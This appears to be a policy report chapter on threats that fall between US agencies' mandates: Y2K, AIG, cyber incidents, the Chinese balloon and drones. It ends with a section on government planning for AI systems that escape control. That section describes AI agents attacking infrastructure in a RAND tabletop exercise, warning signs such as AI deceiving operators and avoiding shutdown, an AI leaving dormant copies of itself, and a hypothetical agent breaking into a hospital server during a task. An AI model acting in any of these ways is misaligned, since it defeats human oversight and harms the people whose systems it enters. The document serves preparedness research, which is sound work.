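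## Other threats without a clear owner, from the year 2000 computer bug to drones

Since the late 1990s, American agencies have faced at least five new threats besides the September 11 attacks that did not match their mandates: a computer bug, an insurance company's derivatives, attacks through computer networks, a Chinese balloon and small drones. These cases failed different parts of the ownership test, and the government tried different remedies.

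### The year 2000 computer bug

In the 1950s and 1960s programmers saved memory, which was expensive, by writing years with two digits, so 1966 became 66. Many of their programs were still running in the 1990s and would treat the year 00 as 1900. This fault, known as Y2K, could delay payments, ground flights and cut off power. The Social Security Administration alone had more than 50 million lines of code to check.

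At first, nobody in the government was responsible for dealing with the year 2000 computer bug. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by Congress's auditor, describes a slow start. A House subcommittee held the first hearing in April 1996. In May 1997 the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, reported that only 21 percent of the most important systems at the 24 largest departments and agencies were ready.

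Later that year a senator called for a Y2K "czar", according to a U.S. Senate account. Three months later, in February 1998, President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. His order, the White House's *Year 2000 Conversion* (1998), put the council's chair in a stronger position than Richard Clarke had in counterterrorism. The chair was to oversee the agencies' work and, with the head of OMB, report on it to the president every quarter. Agency heads had to give the problem their highest priority, provide the information and staff the chair asked for, and send a representative who could commit the agency's resources.

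Clinton chose John Koskinen, a former deputy director of OMB. In Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020), Koskinen writes that he may have been the only person willing to take the job. His council spent an afternoon listing the parts of national life outside the federal government that could fail, and identified 25, including electricity, pharmaceuticals and water treatment. Each went to the agency that knew it best. The Energy Department worked with utilities, for example, and the Federal Reserve with banks. The agencies then had to win over the trade associations, many of which objected that they wrote policy papers and lobbied but never organized operations.

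Lawyers were another obstacle. They had told companies not to discuss Y2K with competitors, because doing so might break antitrust law or lead to lawsuits if the information proved wrong. Congress passed a law in October 1998 that removed much of this risk.

Route Fifty's *GAO* (1998) reported that the GAO wanted Koskinen to be stricter and make key agencies report regularly and write contingency plans, while he thought it was too early to demand that they set further priorities. But by December 1999, OMB reported that 99.9 percent of the most important systems were ready. On January 1, 2000, a ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites failed and did not fully recover for two days. Wind-shear warning systems for air traffic stopped working at eight sites for about two hours, which could have mattered in severe weather. Most other federal failures were minor.

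People immediately asked whether the threat had been real. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the national cost at $100 billion and judged the money well spent. But the committee was surprised that countries that seemed far less prepared also had few problems. It suggested that they had done more work in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized, and that many had simply turned back their computers' clocks. It also noted that experts had expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips built into machinery to fail, and later cut the estimate to 0.001 percent. The late work, if it happened, supports the committee's judgment, but the lower estimate suggests that part of the danger never existed.

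Y2K is still the best case for naming a coordinator in advance, but the response was unusually easy to coordinate. Everyone knew the date, nobody was attacking, and organizations could repair their own computers without asking permission. So Koskinen could succeed with borrowed staff and no power to do the repairs himself.

The council closed in spring 2000 "with its last job done", according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). GAO wanted to preserve some of the council's leadership by giving the government a permanent chief information officer. GAO records that Congress largely did so in 2002 by creating a new office within OMB. That office manages the government's use of technology but has no duty to deal with unfamiliar threats.

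### AIG and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

American International Group (AIG) was mainly an insurer, with operations in 130 countries and $1 trillion in assets at the end of 2007. One subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which the seller promises to cover the buyer's losses if a borrower fails to repay a loan or bond. By December 2005 the subsidiary had $80 billion of these commitments, many of them on securities backed by risky American mortgages.

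The swaps worked much like insurance, but state insurance supervisors could not regulate them because federal law had deregulated this kind of derivative. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which regulated savings banks (thrifts), was responsible for supervising AIG as a whole because AIG had opened a savings bank in 2000. The bank's assets of $1.1 billion were about a thousandth of the group's.

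In *Statement of Michael E. Finn*, Finn (2010), a regional director at the OTS, told the panel overseeing the bailout that Congress had written the law to protect savings banks from their parent companies, and that the OTS had never had the authority to judge what a company's failure would do to the wider economy. The agency did examine AIG as a whole, and it downgraded the company's rating in March 2008. From 2006 it also held annual meetings with AIG's other supervisors. But those supervisors oversaw about 85 percent of the group, measured by capital, and the OTS relied heavily on what they told it.

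As mortgage securities lost value, buyers of the swaps demanded more and more cash as security. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official inquiry into the crisis, the OTS was comfortable with AIG's ability to raise cash in August 2008, but officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York were not. The New York Fed did not supervise AIG. On September 16 it had to lend the company $85 billion, and the government took a stake of about 80 percent.

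At a congressional hearing the following March, a Federal Reserve official said the problem was that no single figure had been in charge. LAist reports that Scott Polakoff, the acting head of the OTS, then asked to comment and said it was time for his agency to accept some responsibility. The Inquiry Commission concluded that the OTS lacked the capability to supervise such a large and complex company, failed to recognize the risk in the swaps, and "did not understand its responsibility to oversee the entire company" (reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2011).

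The OTS therefore had more of a duty than it recognized, as NORAD had before 2001, and too little capacity to carry it out. Finn was still right that even a diligent and expert OTS would have been examining AIG to protect the savings bank, and that nobody had the job of asking what would happen to the banks that had bought AIG's swaps if AIG could not pay.

Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, whose ten voting members are the treasury secretary, the heads of eight financial regulators and an insurance expert. Its duties under the U.S. Code's *§ 5322. Council authority* include identifying gaps in regulation that could threaten financial stability and providing a forum to resolve disputes over jurisdiction. The council covers only finance, but it has a standing duty to look for gaps, which the reforms after September 11 mostly left out.

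But the council can do little about the gaps it finds. Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains that the council is not a regulator but can recommend action to a member agency or, if no agency has the power to act, to Congress. In 15 years, it used its formal power to recommend action to agencies only once, on money market funds in 2012. It rarely made formal recommendations to Congress, and Congress acted on none of them.

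The council's one strong power is to put a financial company that is not a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision, by a two-thirds vote that includes the treasury secretary. This would have filled the gap in AIG's supervision, but the council was slow to use it. In July 2012, nearly four years after the rescue, *AIG Remains in TARP*, a report by the bailout's inspector general, noted that for more than two years no banking regulator had overseen AIG's non-insurance financial business as a whole. The council eventually designated AIG and three other companies for Federal Reserve supervision, and released all four by 2018.

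It has designated no company since. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the oversight council's designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. Officials said they had no company to consider. The inspectors accepted this because two other committees had met regularly to look for risks, and they suggested changing the charter.

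The treasury secretary sets the council's agenda, so its idea of a threat changes with the administration. Recent secretaries have added and dropped climate change as a risk, for example, according to the Congressional Research Service. In March 2026 the council proposed largely returning to its 2019 guidance, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* predicted that this would make designations harder. In September the council heard that the financial system was resilient and approved a $9.3 million budget for the next year, according to Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). The council has never had to show that it could close a gap quickly, though none of this proves that it has missed one.

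### Cyber incidents and PPD-41

When the Senate's Y2K committee disbanded in February 2000, it predicted that protecting infrastructure from hackers would be the next major challenge. It counted 15 agencies that shared the funding for this work and nine congressional committees that oversaw them. An intrusion into a company's network could be a crime, an act of espionage or preparation for war, and the first people to notice it usually could not tell which.

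President Obama responded on July 26, 2016, with PPD-41, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). It applies to any event on a computer network that actually or imminently endangers computers, the information on them, or the physical equipment they control. A "significant" incident is one likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations or the economy, or to the public's confidence, civil liberties, health or safety. Agencies divide the work the same way for every incident, but PPD-41 names lead agencies only for significant ones.

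| Line of work | Lead in a significant incident | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force of investigators | Collect evidence at the victim's site, attribute the attack, find other victims, disrupt the attacker |
| Asset response | Department of Homeland Security, through an operations center that later became part of CISA | Help the victim protect its systems, identify others at risk, limit the spread |
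| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center | Combine what agencies know, find what they don't know, help to weaken the adversary |
| Managing the effects on the victim | The victim itself | Keep operating, meet legal duties, deal with customers and the press |

Suppose hackers lock the patient records of a private hospital, and the hospital calls the FBI. The FBI must quickly tell the other agencies concerned. Its agents copy the affected servers and try to trace the hackers. CISA's staff help the hospital restore its records, and they check whether other hospitals use the same vulnerable software. Intelligence analysts look for signs that a foreign government is involved. The hospital decides how to keep treating patients, and the federal agencies generally let it decide when to tell the public.

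If the incident is significant, the agencies coordinate through a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. Committees of the National Security Council can order one, and any two agencies that regularly take part in the council's cyber committee can request one. The agencies must also form a group if the incident affects infrastructure whose failure could be catastrophic for a region or the country. According to an annex posted by the National Security Archive, the group dissolves once the response no longer needs more than one agency's powers or resources.

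PPD-41 established who does which job, a real improvement on the earlier overlap, but it deliberately gave nobody authority over the whole response. It also did little about missing information, because it did not require companies to report anything.

Both weaknesses mattered in December 2020, when the private security company FireEye discovered that Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' widely used network management software. The hackers had been inside several federal agencies' networks for months. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group, with support from the NSA. In a January 2022 review, the GAO reported that this central forum had improved coordination, but that sharing information among agencies was often slow and difficult. Two months later, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical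 infrastructure to report serious incidents to CISA, but left CISA to write the detailed rules. Reporting was still under discussion in March 2026, when Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, spoke about possible changes to the reporting rules, according to *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime* (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026).

PPD-41 appears to still be in force. It is a presidential directive, so any president could have replaced it without Congress. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024), a draft update of the plan that puts PPD-41 into practice, kept the directive's structure. Before the Trump administration published its cyber strategy on March 6, 2026, PYMNTS cited a report that officials planned to review PPD-41 and might revise it. There is still no public sign of a new directive.

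The organizations around PPD-41 have changed more than its text. Congress created CISA in 2018 and the post of national cyber director in 2021, both after the directive was issued, so it gives the director no role. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced a reorganization that would move the work of the Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center to other parts of her office. The office would still lead intelligence support, but without the separate center meant to provide it.

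### The Chinese balloon of February 2023

On January 28, 2023, a Chinese surveillance balloon came within range of Alaska at about 60,000 feet. It drifted across Canada and entered the continental United States over Idaho on January 31. The public learned of it when people in Montana saw it, and an Air Force fighter shot it down off South Carolina on February 4.

NORAD clearly had the duty to watch for such an object, and it did see this one. But at least four Chinese balloons had crossed American territory in earlier years, and intelligence agencies identified them only afterwards. General Glen VanHerck, NORAD's commander, told reporters on February 6 that his command had not detected them and called this a "domain awareness gap".

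A few days later he explained part of the reason. Radars pick up birds, weather and other clutter, so operators set filters that hide slow-moving objects. NORAD's operators were looking for aircraft and missiles. A balloon moves at about the speed of the wind, so the radar could have received its echo without any operator seeing it.

Authority to shoot the balloon down was a lesser problem. VanHerck said he could not do so on his own initiative when it neared Alaska, because it showed no hostile intent and posed no physical military threat. President Biden approved shooting it down on February 1, and the military then waited until the debris would fall into the sea.

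NORAD got the missing information within days by changing its radar filters to show smaller and slower objects. Fighters shot down three of these objects on February 10, 11 and 12, over Alaska, the Yukon and Lake Huron. The pilots used missiles that cost more than $400,000 each, and one missed. Biden said on February 16 that the three objects were most likely private or scientific balloons. A hobby club in Illinois had lost contact with one of its balloons near the Yukon at about the time of the shootdown there.

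NORAD could now see slow objects but could not tell which ones were threats, because nobody kept a full list of the harmless ones. Biden ordered officials to draw up an inventory of unmanned objects in American airspace and to update the rules for launching them. In 2024 Congress told the FAA to convene a committee on tracking high-altitude balloons. Keeping track of harmless objects was a civilian regulator's job, and that work has moved far more slowly than the change to the radars.

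### Drones over bases and New Jersey

The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2024 that drones had flown over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights in December 2023. Langley was one of the two bases from which NORAD sent up fighters on September 11. The Air Force could see the drones and had weapons that could destroy them, but it did not shoot any down. Officials considered jamming the drones' signals but worried about disrupting emergency calls and other communications nearby. They never publicly identified who was flying the drones.

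The law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime, even if it is hovering over a prison yard. Detecting one can also be a crime. Anyone may use cameras or microphones, and radar raises few problems, but the most useful detectors intercept the radio link between a drone and its operator. In 2020 the Justice Department and three other agencies warned that this could violate wiretapping laws. Congress had made exceptions for some federal agencies in 2016 and 2018.

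| Body | Could it intercept a drone's radio link? | Could it disable or destroy the drone? |
|---|---|---|
| Military, at sites with certain missions, such as nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the drone was a threat |
| Military, at other bases | Legally doubtful | Only in self-defense |
| Departments of Justice and Homeland Security | Yes, to protect certain sites and events | Yes, to protect the same sites and events |
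| FAA | Only for limited purposes, such as tests at airports | It could fine operators but had no force to stop a drone |
| State and local police | Legally risky | No |

The following winter the problem spread beyond military bases. From mid-November 2024, people in New Jersey reported drones at night, some of them near Picatinny Arsenal, an Army research site. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips and found about 100 worth pursuing. Local police took many of the calls but had no authority to stop a drone and few lawful ways to identify one. On December 16 the FBI, the FAA and the Departments of Homeland Security and Defense said jointly that people had seen lawful drones, ordinary aircraft and stars. In January 2025 the new administration said that the FAA had authorized many of the drones for research and other purposes.

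If that is right, there was hardly any threat in New Jersey. But four agencies took about a month to say so, and many residents did not believe them. The incursions over bases, however, were real. General Gregory Guillot, VanHerck's successor, told Congress that the military had recorded about 350 drone detections at some 100 installations in 2024. Many of these bases lacked the authority to act, and information was lacking almost everywhere.

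President Trump set up a White House task force on drones in the airspace in June 2025. In August Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Army to create Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to replace an office that had coordinated the military's work on small drones since 2020. The new task force had its own power to buy equipment. Neither task force could change the criminal law, but Congress did in December 2025 with the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense bill. The act lets state and local police stop dangerous drones in certain places after federal training. In January 2026 the Pentagon told base commanders that they could act against drones beyond the fence line.

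More agencies could then use force against drones, and in less than three months the gap in authority had become an overlap. On the night of February 10, 2026, the FAA announced that it was closing the airspace over El Paso, Texas, for ten days, but it reopened the airspace the next morning. The Associated Press reported that the closure followed a dispute with the Pentagon about using an anti-drone laser near the airport. Later that month, members of Congress said that the military had used a laser to shoot down a drone belonging to another federal agency, Customs and Border Protection.

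### What the remedies could and could not do

| Case | What was missing | Main remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2000 bug | Anyone with a duty to deal with the whole problem | Named coordinator with a council | Few failures; closed in 2000 |
| AIG | Duty as the OTS understood it, and capacity | Council to find gaps | Four companies designated, none since 2014 |
| Cyber incidents | Clear division of duties | Lead agency for each job | Clearer roles, slow sharing of information |
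| Chinese balloon | Information | New radar settings | Quick detection, but three probably harmless objects shot down |
| Drones | Authority and information | Task forces, then a new law | More agencies able to act, with early conflicts |

The remedies that worked best gave agencies what they lacked. NORAD needed to detect slow objects, and adjusting the radars let it do so within days. Local police needed legal authority to stop drones, which coordination could not give them. A coordinator was enough for Y2K because agencies already had the right to repair their own systems.

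New law was the slowest remedy. Congress gave federal departments powers against drones in 2018 but took seven more years to extend them to local police, partly because of worries about privacy and the safety of other aircraft. A president can create a task force in a day, but it has only the powers its members already hold and may lose influence when the president turns to something else. Naming lead agencies is a more lasting remedy, and it prevents arguments about who should start the response if the incident resembles those the planners expected.

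A council seems the best remedy for threats nobody has thought of yet, because members who see different parts of a problem can compare what they know. The Financial Stability Oversight Council is the only one of these bodies with a permanent legal duty to look for gaps. But its members are the heads of the agencies whose mandates have the gaps, and they may not want to give up jurisdiction or take on unattractive work. The council would probably need the power to assign a new threat to one of its members until Congress could act.

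### The gaps that nobody investigates

These cases, like September 11, are known mainly because something went wrong or alarmed the public, so they are a poor guide to how often new threats fall between mandates. Suppose, for example, that 100 new threats appear over some decades, and that 80 have a clear owner and 20 do not. Disaster follows in one of the 80 and in four of the 20, and each disaster leads to an official inquiry. Four of the five inquiries will find that nobody was responsible for the threat, and a reader of their reports might conclude that most new threats lack a clear owner, when only a fifth do. The other 16 threats without an owner cause no disaster, and no one investigates them.

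The example also shows that ownership can matter a great deal even if gaps are fairly rare. A threat without an owner is 16 times as likely to end in disaster (4 in 20, against 1 in 80). Nobody could work this out from the inquiries alone, because they leave out the 95 threats that didn't end in disaster.

Y2K has the same problem in reverse. When he took the job, Koskinen said that if things went well, everyone would ask what the fuss had been about. The Senate committee also thought the full extent of failures might never be known, because companies had no incentive to report faults they had quietly fixed. It found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international Y2K center, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries.

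The earlier balloons crossed the country without anyone at NORAD noticing. They did no obvious damage and led to no public inquiry until a later one was visible from the ground. Auditors and exercises can sometimes find a gap like this before anyone gets hurt, but finding it doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Clarke's exercise with the imaginary Learjet found a gap in 1998 that was still there three years later.

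## Planning for AI systems that escape control, 2023 to June 2026

Researchers and officials rehearsed a serious incident caused by an AI agent before one had occurred, much as Clarke had rehearsed a suicide attack by air in 1998. From 2023 the US government also gave several agencies work on the risks of AI, mostly testing models before companies released them. By June 2026 no order or plan had named an agency to lead the response if an AI system attacked someone without being told to.

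### The first assignments

President Biden signed an executive order on AI in late October 2023. Among much else, it set thresholds above which companies had to report to the government on their most powerful models. The Commerce Department almost immediately set up a US AI Safety Institute within NIST, its standards agency. According to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), the institute's budget was small and partly borrowed. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024, and a federal technology fund promised another $10 million, some of which NIST has already paid back.

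CISA held tabletop exercises on AI incidents in June and September 2024. The FBI, the NSA, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the first. CISA used the results to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook defined an AI cybersecurity incident as one that endangers an AI system, other systems that depend on it, or the information they hold, so an attack by an AI system on an ordinary hospital computer would not count.

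President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, ending the reporting thresholds, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*. The administration kept the institute and in mid-2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Early in 2025 the administration also dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated major hacks and published the lessons. The board could not force companies to hand over information. Egan and colleagues wanted the government to create a similar board for AI incidents, with full-time members and the power to issue subpoenas.

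### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan, which is mainly about helping American companies build and sell AI but includes a short passage on preparing for AI incidents. The table lists the most relevant tasks, taken from the plan's text in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

| Task | Who leads | Who helps |
|---|---|---|
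| Add AI to the standards, response frameworks, best practices and portable kits that incident-response teams use | NIST, including CAISI | AI and cybersecurity companies |
| Revise CISA's incident playbooks so that agencies' security officers consult AI officials, including CAISI | Nobody named | Other agencies update their own playbooks |
| Encourage the sharing of information about AI vulnerabilities | Defense Department, Homeland Security and the director of national intelligence's office | Four White House offices |
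| Set up a center where operators of infrastructure can share warnings about AI threats | Homeland Security | CAISI and the national cyber director |
| Test advanced models for risks to national security | CAISI | Agencies with expertise in weapons and hacking |

The White House wanted agencies to be ready "if systems fail", so that they could respond quickly and limit any damage to critical services. But the tasks it gave them were all preparation, and the plan did not say who would take charge once an incident began. It assigned three leaders and four helpers to share information about vulnerabilities.

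Egan and colleagues called the plan a high-level blueprint and proposed making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks. They estimated it would need about 100 staff and $59.2 million a year. They also wanted CISA to lead regular exercises with AI companies, because the companies would probably be among the first to notice an AI incident.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill to give part of the work to a different agency, the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would cover AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to take part in a testing program at the department and hand over code, training data or the model itself on request. Anyone who released a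 model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

The tests would estimate how likely each system was to cause an "adverse AI incident". The first kind of incident the bill lists is a "loss-of-control scenario", which the senators defined very broadly. The definition covers an AI system that resists being shut down or pursues goals its designers did not intend, but also one that deviates from its operator's rules. It would arguably cover a chatbot that gave a long answer after being told to keep it short.

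The bill would have the department recommend ways to contain a dangerous system and draw up options, including nationalization, for Congress to consider if AI far beyond human ability seemed likely. It would not let the department stop a system that was already attacking someone, or direct other agencies' efforts to stop it. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action after the day the bill was introduced, when the Senate sent it to the commerce committee.

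### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which the research organization RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. The players played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator acted as the national security advisor. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation.

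| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals (the most senior officials) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

RAND invited people from the Defense, State, Treasury and Commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. Smith and colleagues do not list the Justice Department or Homeland Security, the two departments that lead the response to a serious cyber incident under PPD-41.

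The scenario began in late 2025 or early 2026. In the first turn, someone had attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. The attacks had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The players had to advise the president although nobody knew who was responsible.

The response they wanted depended almost entirely on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks before the agent spread. The government could hardly mobilize against China while asking for its close cooperation.

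The players in all four runs therefore wanted better ways to find out quickly who or what had carried out an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of infrastructure and military communications, or isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. But they said the possibility of more attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. This is dangerous because the government would be under the most pressure to act when it knew the least about the attacker.

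The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had confirmed that AI agents had carried out the attack by themselves. The agents were now spreading through computer systems around the world and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate with anyone.

Players in every run wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. They also wanted to shut down vehicles, robots and other machines that the agents might control, but doubted that the government could. The government would need help from the companies that made and ran the machines, some of which were abroad. The players also did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors.

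Some problems came up in only one or two runs. One group realized the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks the government would use to organize its response. Two groups discussed what to tell the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the government needed.

The players said the United States had no detailed plan for such an attack and had not built the capabilities to carry out such a plan. They also suggested writing rules of engagement for AI agents, much as Pentagon officials in the Learjet exercise had needed rules for using fighter jets.

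Smith and colleagues list seven main issues and five kinds of plan that emerged from the exercise, but neither list includes the choice of a lead agency. This is perhaps because the players represented the whole cabinet and sat in one room, so they could settle who did what by talking. A real incident would start much lower down, perhaps with a security analyst who finds an unfamiliar program on a server and has to decide whom to call.

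### What the exercise cannot show

A two-hour game with invited players cannot show how likely such an attack is, or how agencies with thousands of trained staff would cope with one. Two-thirds of the players were analysts rather than current or former officials, and only the fourth run was played entirely by officials. RAND also designed the scenario to explore loss of control, and its note-takers were looking for missing capabilities and plans, so they were likely to find some.

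The players also learned from the scenario after a week that AI agents were responsible, so they did not have to solve the hardest problem themselves. Real investigators might need much longer or never be certain. We can therefore learn more from the exercise about how people would behave with or without a clear answer than about how they would reach one.

The finding that there was no plan is more convincing than the rest, because the players included former deputy secretaries and people who had carried out national security policy for years, and some of them would probably have known of one. A secret plan could still have existed that none of the players knew about or could mention.

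RAND has since run exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. The exercises dealt with people misusing AI for cyberattacks (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

### The Institute for Security and Technology's exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, held a similar exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025, during a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes players acting as the CIA, the State Department, China and others. They received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. They then received signs of foreign interference and a hint that China might have developed artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual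 task a person can.

One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of this, and that it seemed impossible to write a plan covering every threat. He is probably right, which makes it more important to decide in advance who is in charge. On September 11, Ben Sliney had the authority to order every aircraft in the country to land, even though he had no plan for doing so.

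*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes two exercises IST ran involving loss of control. The exercises supported the earlier suspicion of IST's working group that policymakers knew much less about the subject than AI researchers did.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose a system based on indications and warning, a method for anticipating surprise attacks that the CIA's Counterterrorist Center never applied to hijacked aircraft. Analysts would watch for seven signs, including AI systems that deceive their operators, avoid being shut down or obtain computing resources without permission. Researchers had already seen all seven in some form by February 2026. The alarm levels run from 0, when there are no signs anywhere, to 5, when people can no longer correct the AI system and the harm is widespread. At level 1 the signs appear only in research, and at level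 2 they begin to appear in isolated cases in ordinary use.

IST said that it would keep monitoring the signs itself. As a think tank, it can collect published cases, but it cannot require an AI company to report an incident the company has kept quiet.

### When to raise the alarm, and what to do next

In July 2025, before the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, Somani and colleagues at RAND studied how governments might prepare for losing control of an AI system. They found no agreement on which abilities would let a system escape control or which warning signs mattered most. Governments relied mainly on companies to test and monitor their own models, which might behave differently in tests than in real use.

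There was also no clear threshold at which a loss of control should lead to an emergency response. Without one, a company that found one of its agents had copied files from a stranger's server could justify either switching the agent off and treating the matter as a bug or calling the FBI at once. Somani and colleagues suggested that governments consider mandatory reporting, protection for whistleblowers, and regular emergency drills at AI companies.

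Researchers had also written far more about preventing a loss of control than about what to do after one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) tried to fill part of this gap for the worst cases, in which regaining control would be extremely costly. He distinguished accidents from cases in which an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

An accident might involve several AI systems that react to one another too quickly for people to follow. For such accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic stops set up beforehand, like those that halt trading when share prices plunge. Disconnecting the systems usually ends the problem.

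An AI system that works against its operators may adapt to whatever they do, for example by leaving dormant copies of itself on other machines. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends planning a series of increasingly drastic steps, from isolating a few computers to shutting down parts of the internet or the power grid. Engineers can install circuit breakers without knowing who will be in charge, but the most drastic steps require an order from someone with the legal authority to cut off a city's electricity, who will want to be sure of the cause first.

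### NIST's two kinds of AI incident

NIST began work on the Action Plan's first incident-response task with a workshop on May 14, 2026, where Raunak and Cihon divided incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction. NIST planned cybersecurity guidance for attacks, and separate guidance on harm to national security and public safety for misuse and malfunction.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a piece of software. The agent works out that a hospital's server holds a useful file, so it breaks in and takes it. Malfunction is the only category left for this incident, because nobody attacked the AI, and nobody misused it either, since the company never mentioned the hospital.

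The hospital would see an intruder in its network and treat the break-in as an ordinary cyberattack, while the company that ran the agent would treat it as a product fault. Both might follow sensible guidance, but the company's engineers could spend a day looking for the cause of the fault while the agent was still inside the hospital's computers.

This criticism has limits, because Raunak and Cihon offered the categories for discussion and the workshop included a panel on roles and responsibilities for AI agents. A broad category is also harmless if the guidance within it treats different cases differently. NIST later recognized control incidents in the guide it wrote with NSA and CISA, but NIST's guidance is voluntary and it cannot assign duties to other agencies.

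### The dispute over who tests models

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. Officials in Washington were soon arguing about who should test such models. Someone involved called the dispute a "knife fight", according to *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, Washington Post).

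The Next Web describes three sides. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, proposed a large testing center under the director of national intelligence. Supporters of a role for the intelligence agencies argued that models able to attack computers were those agencies' responsibility. Commerce officials wanted to keep testing in a civilian agency. They feared that companies would stop cooperating voluntarily if intelligence agencies ran the tests, and that other countries would regard the center as part of a weapons program. A third group, close to the industry, thought that almost any regulation would slow American companies.

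The NSA was already testing Mythos at the time, Defense One (2026) reported. On May 5, the Commerce Department's CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the tests would take place in classified environments. CAISI already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it now had access to models from all the leading American developers.

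A few days later the announcement disappeared from the web. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’*, published by CNN, reported that the White House had asked CAISI to delete it because it would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay away from meetings with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials later told CAISI to pause publication of its model reviews while the government put the order into effect.

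CAISI was in a weak position to resist. According to Gold, it had roughly 30 staff and less than $15 million in annual funding. It also had no permanent director. Britain's AI Security Institute had three times the staff and a much larger budget. Even so, some officials told Gold that CAISI was the only agency with the right people for the work.

Several agencies wanted the job of testing AI models. This is consistent with James Q. Wilson's theory that agencies prefer to avoid awkward new jobs, because testing gave an agency early access to the most capable models and influence over a very important industry. Published accounts of the dispute over testing describe no similar contest to lead the response to an incident, a job that would bring less influence and more blame.

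The dispute also concerned only part of what a responsible agency would need. Tests before release can show that a model is able to break into a bank, but the government would need another way to detect that an agent is currently inside a particular bank's network.

### The executive order of June 2026

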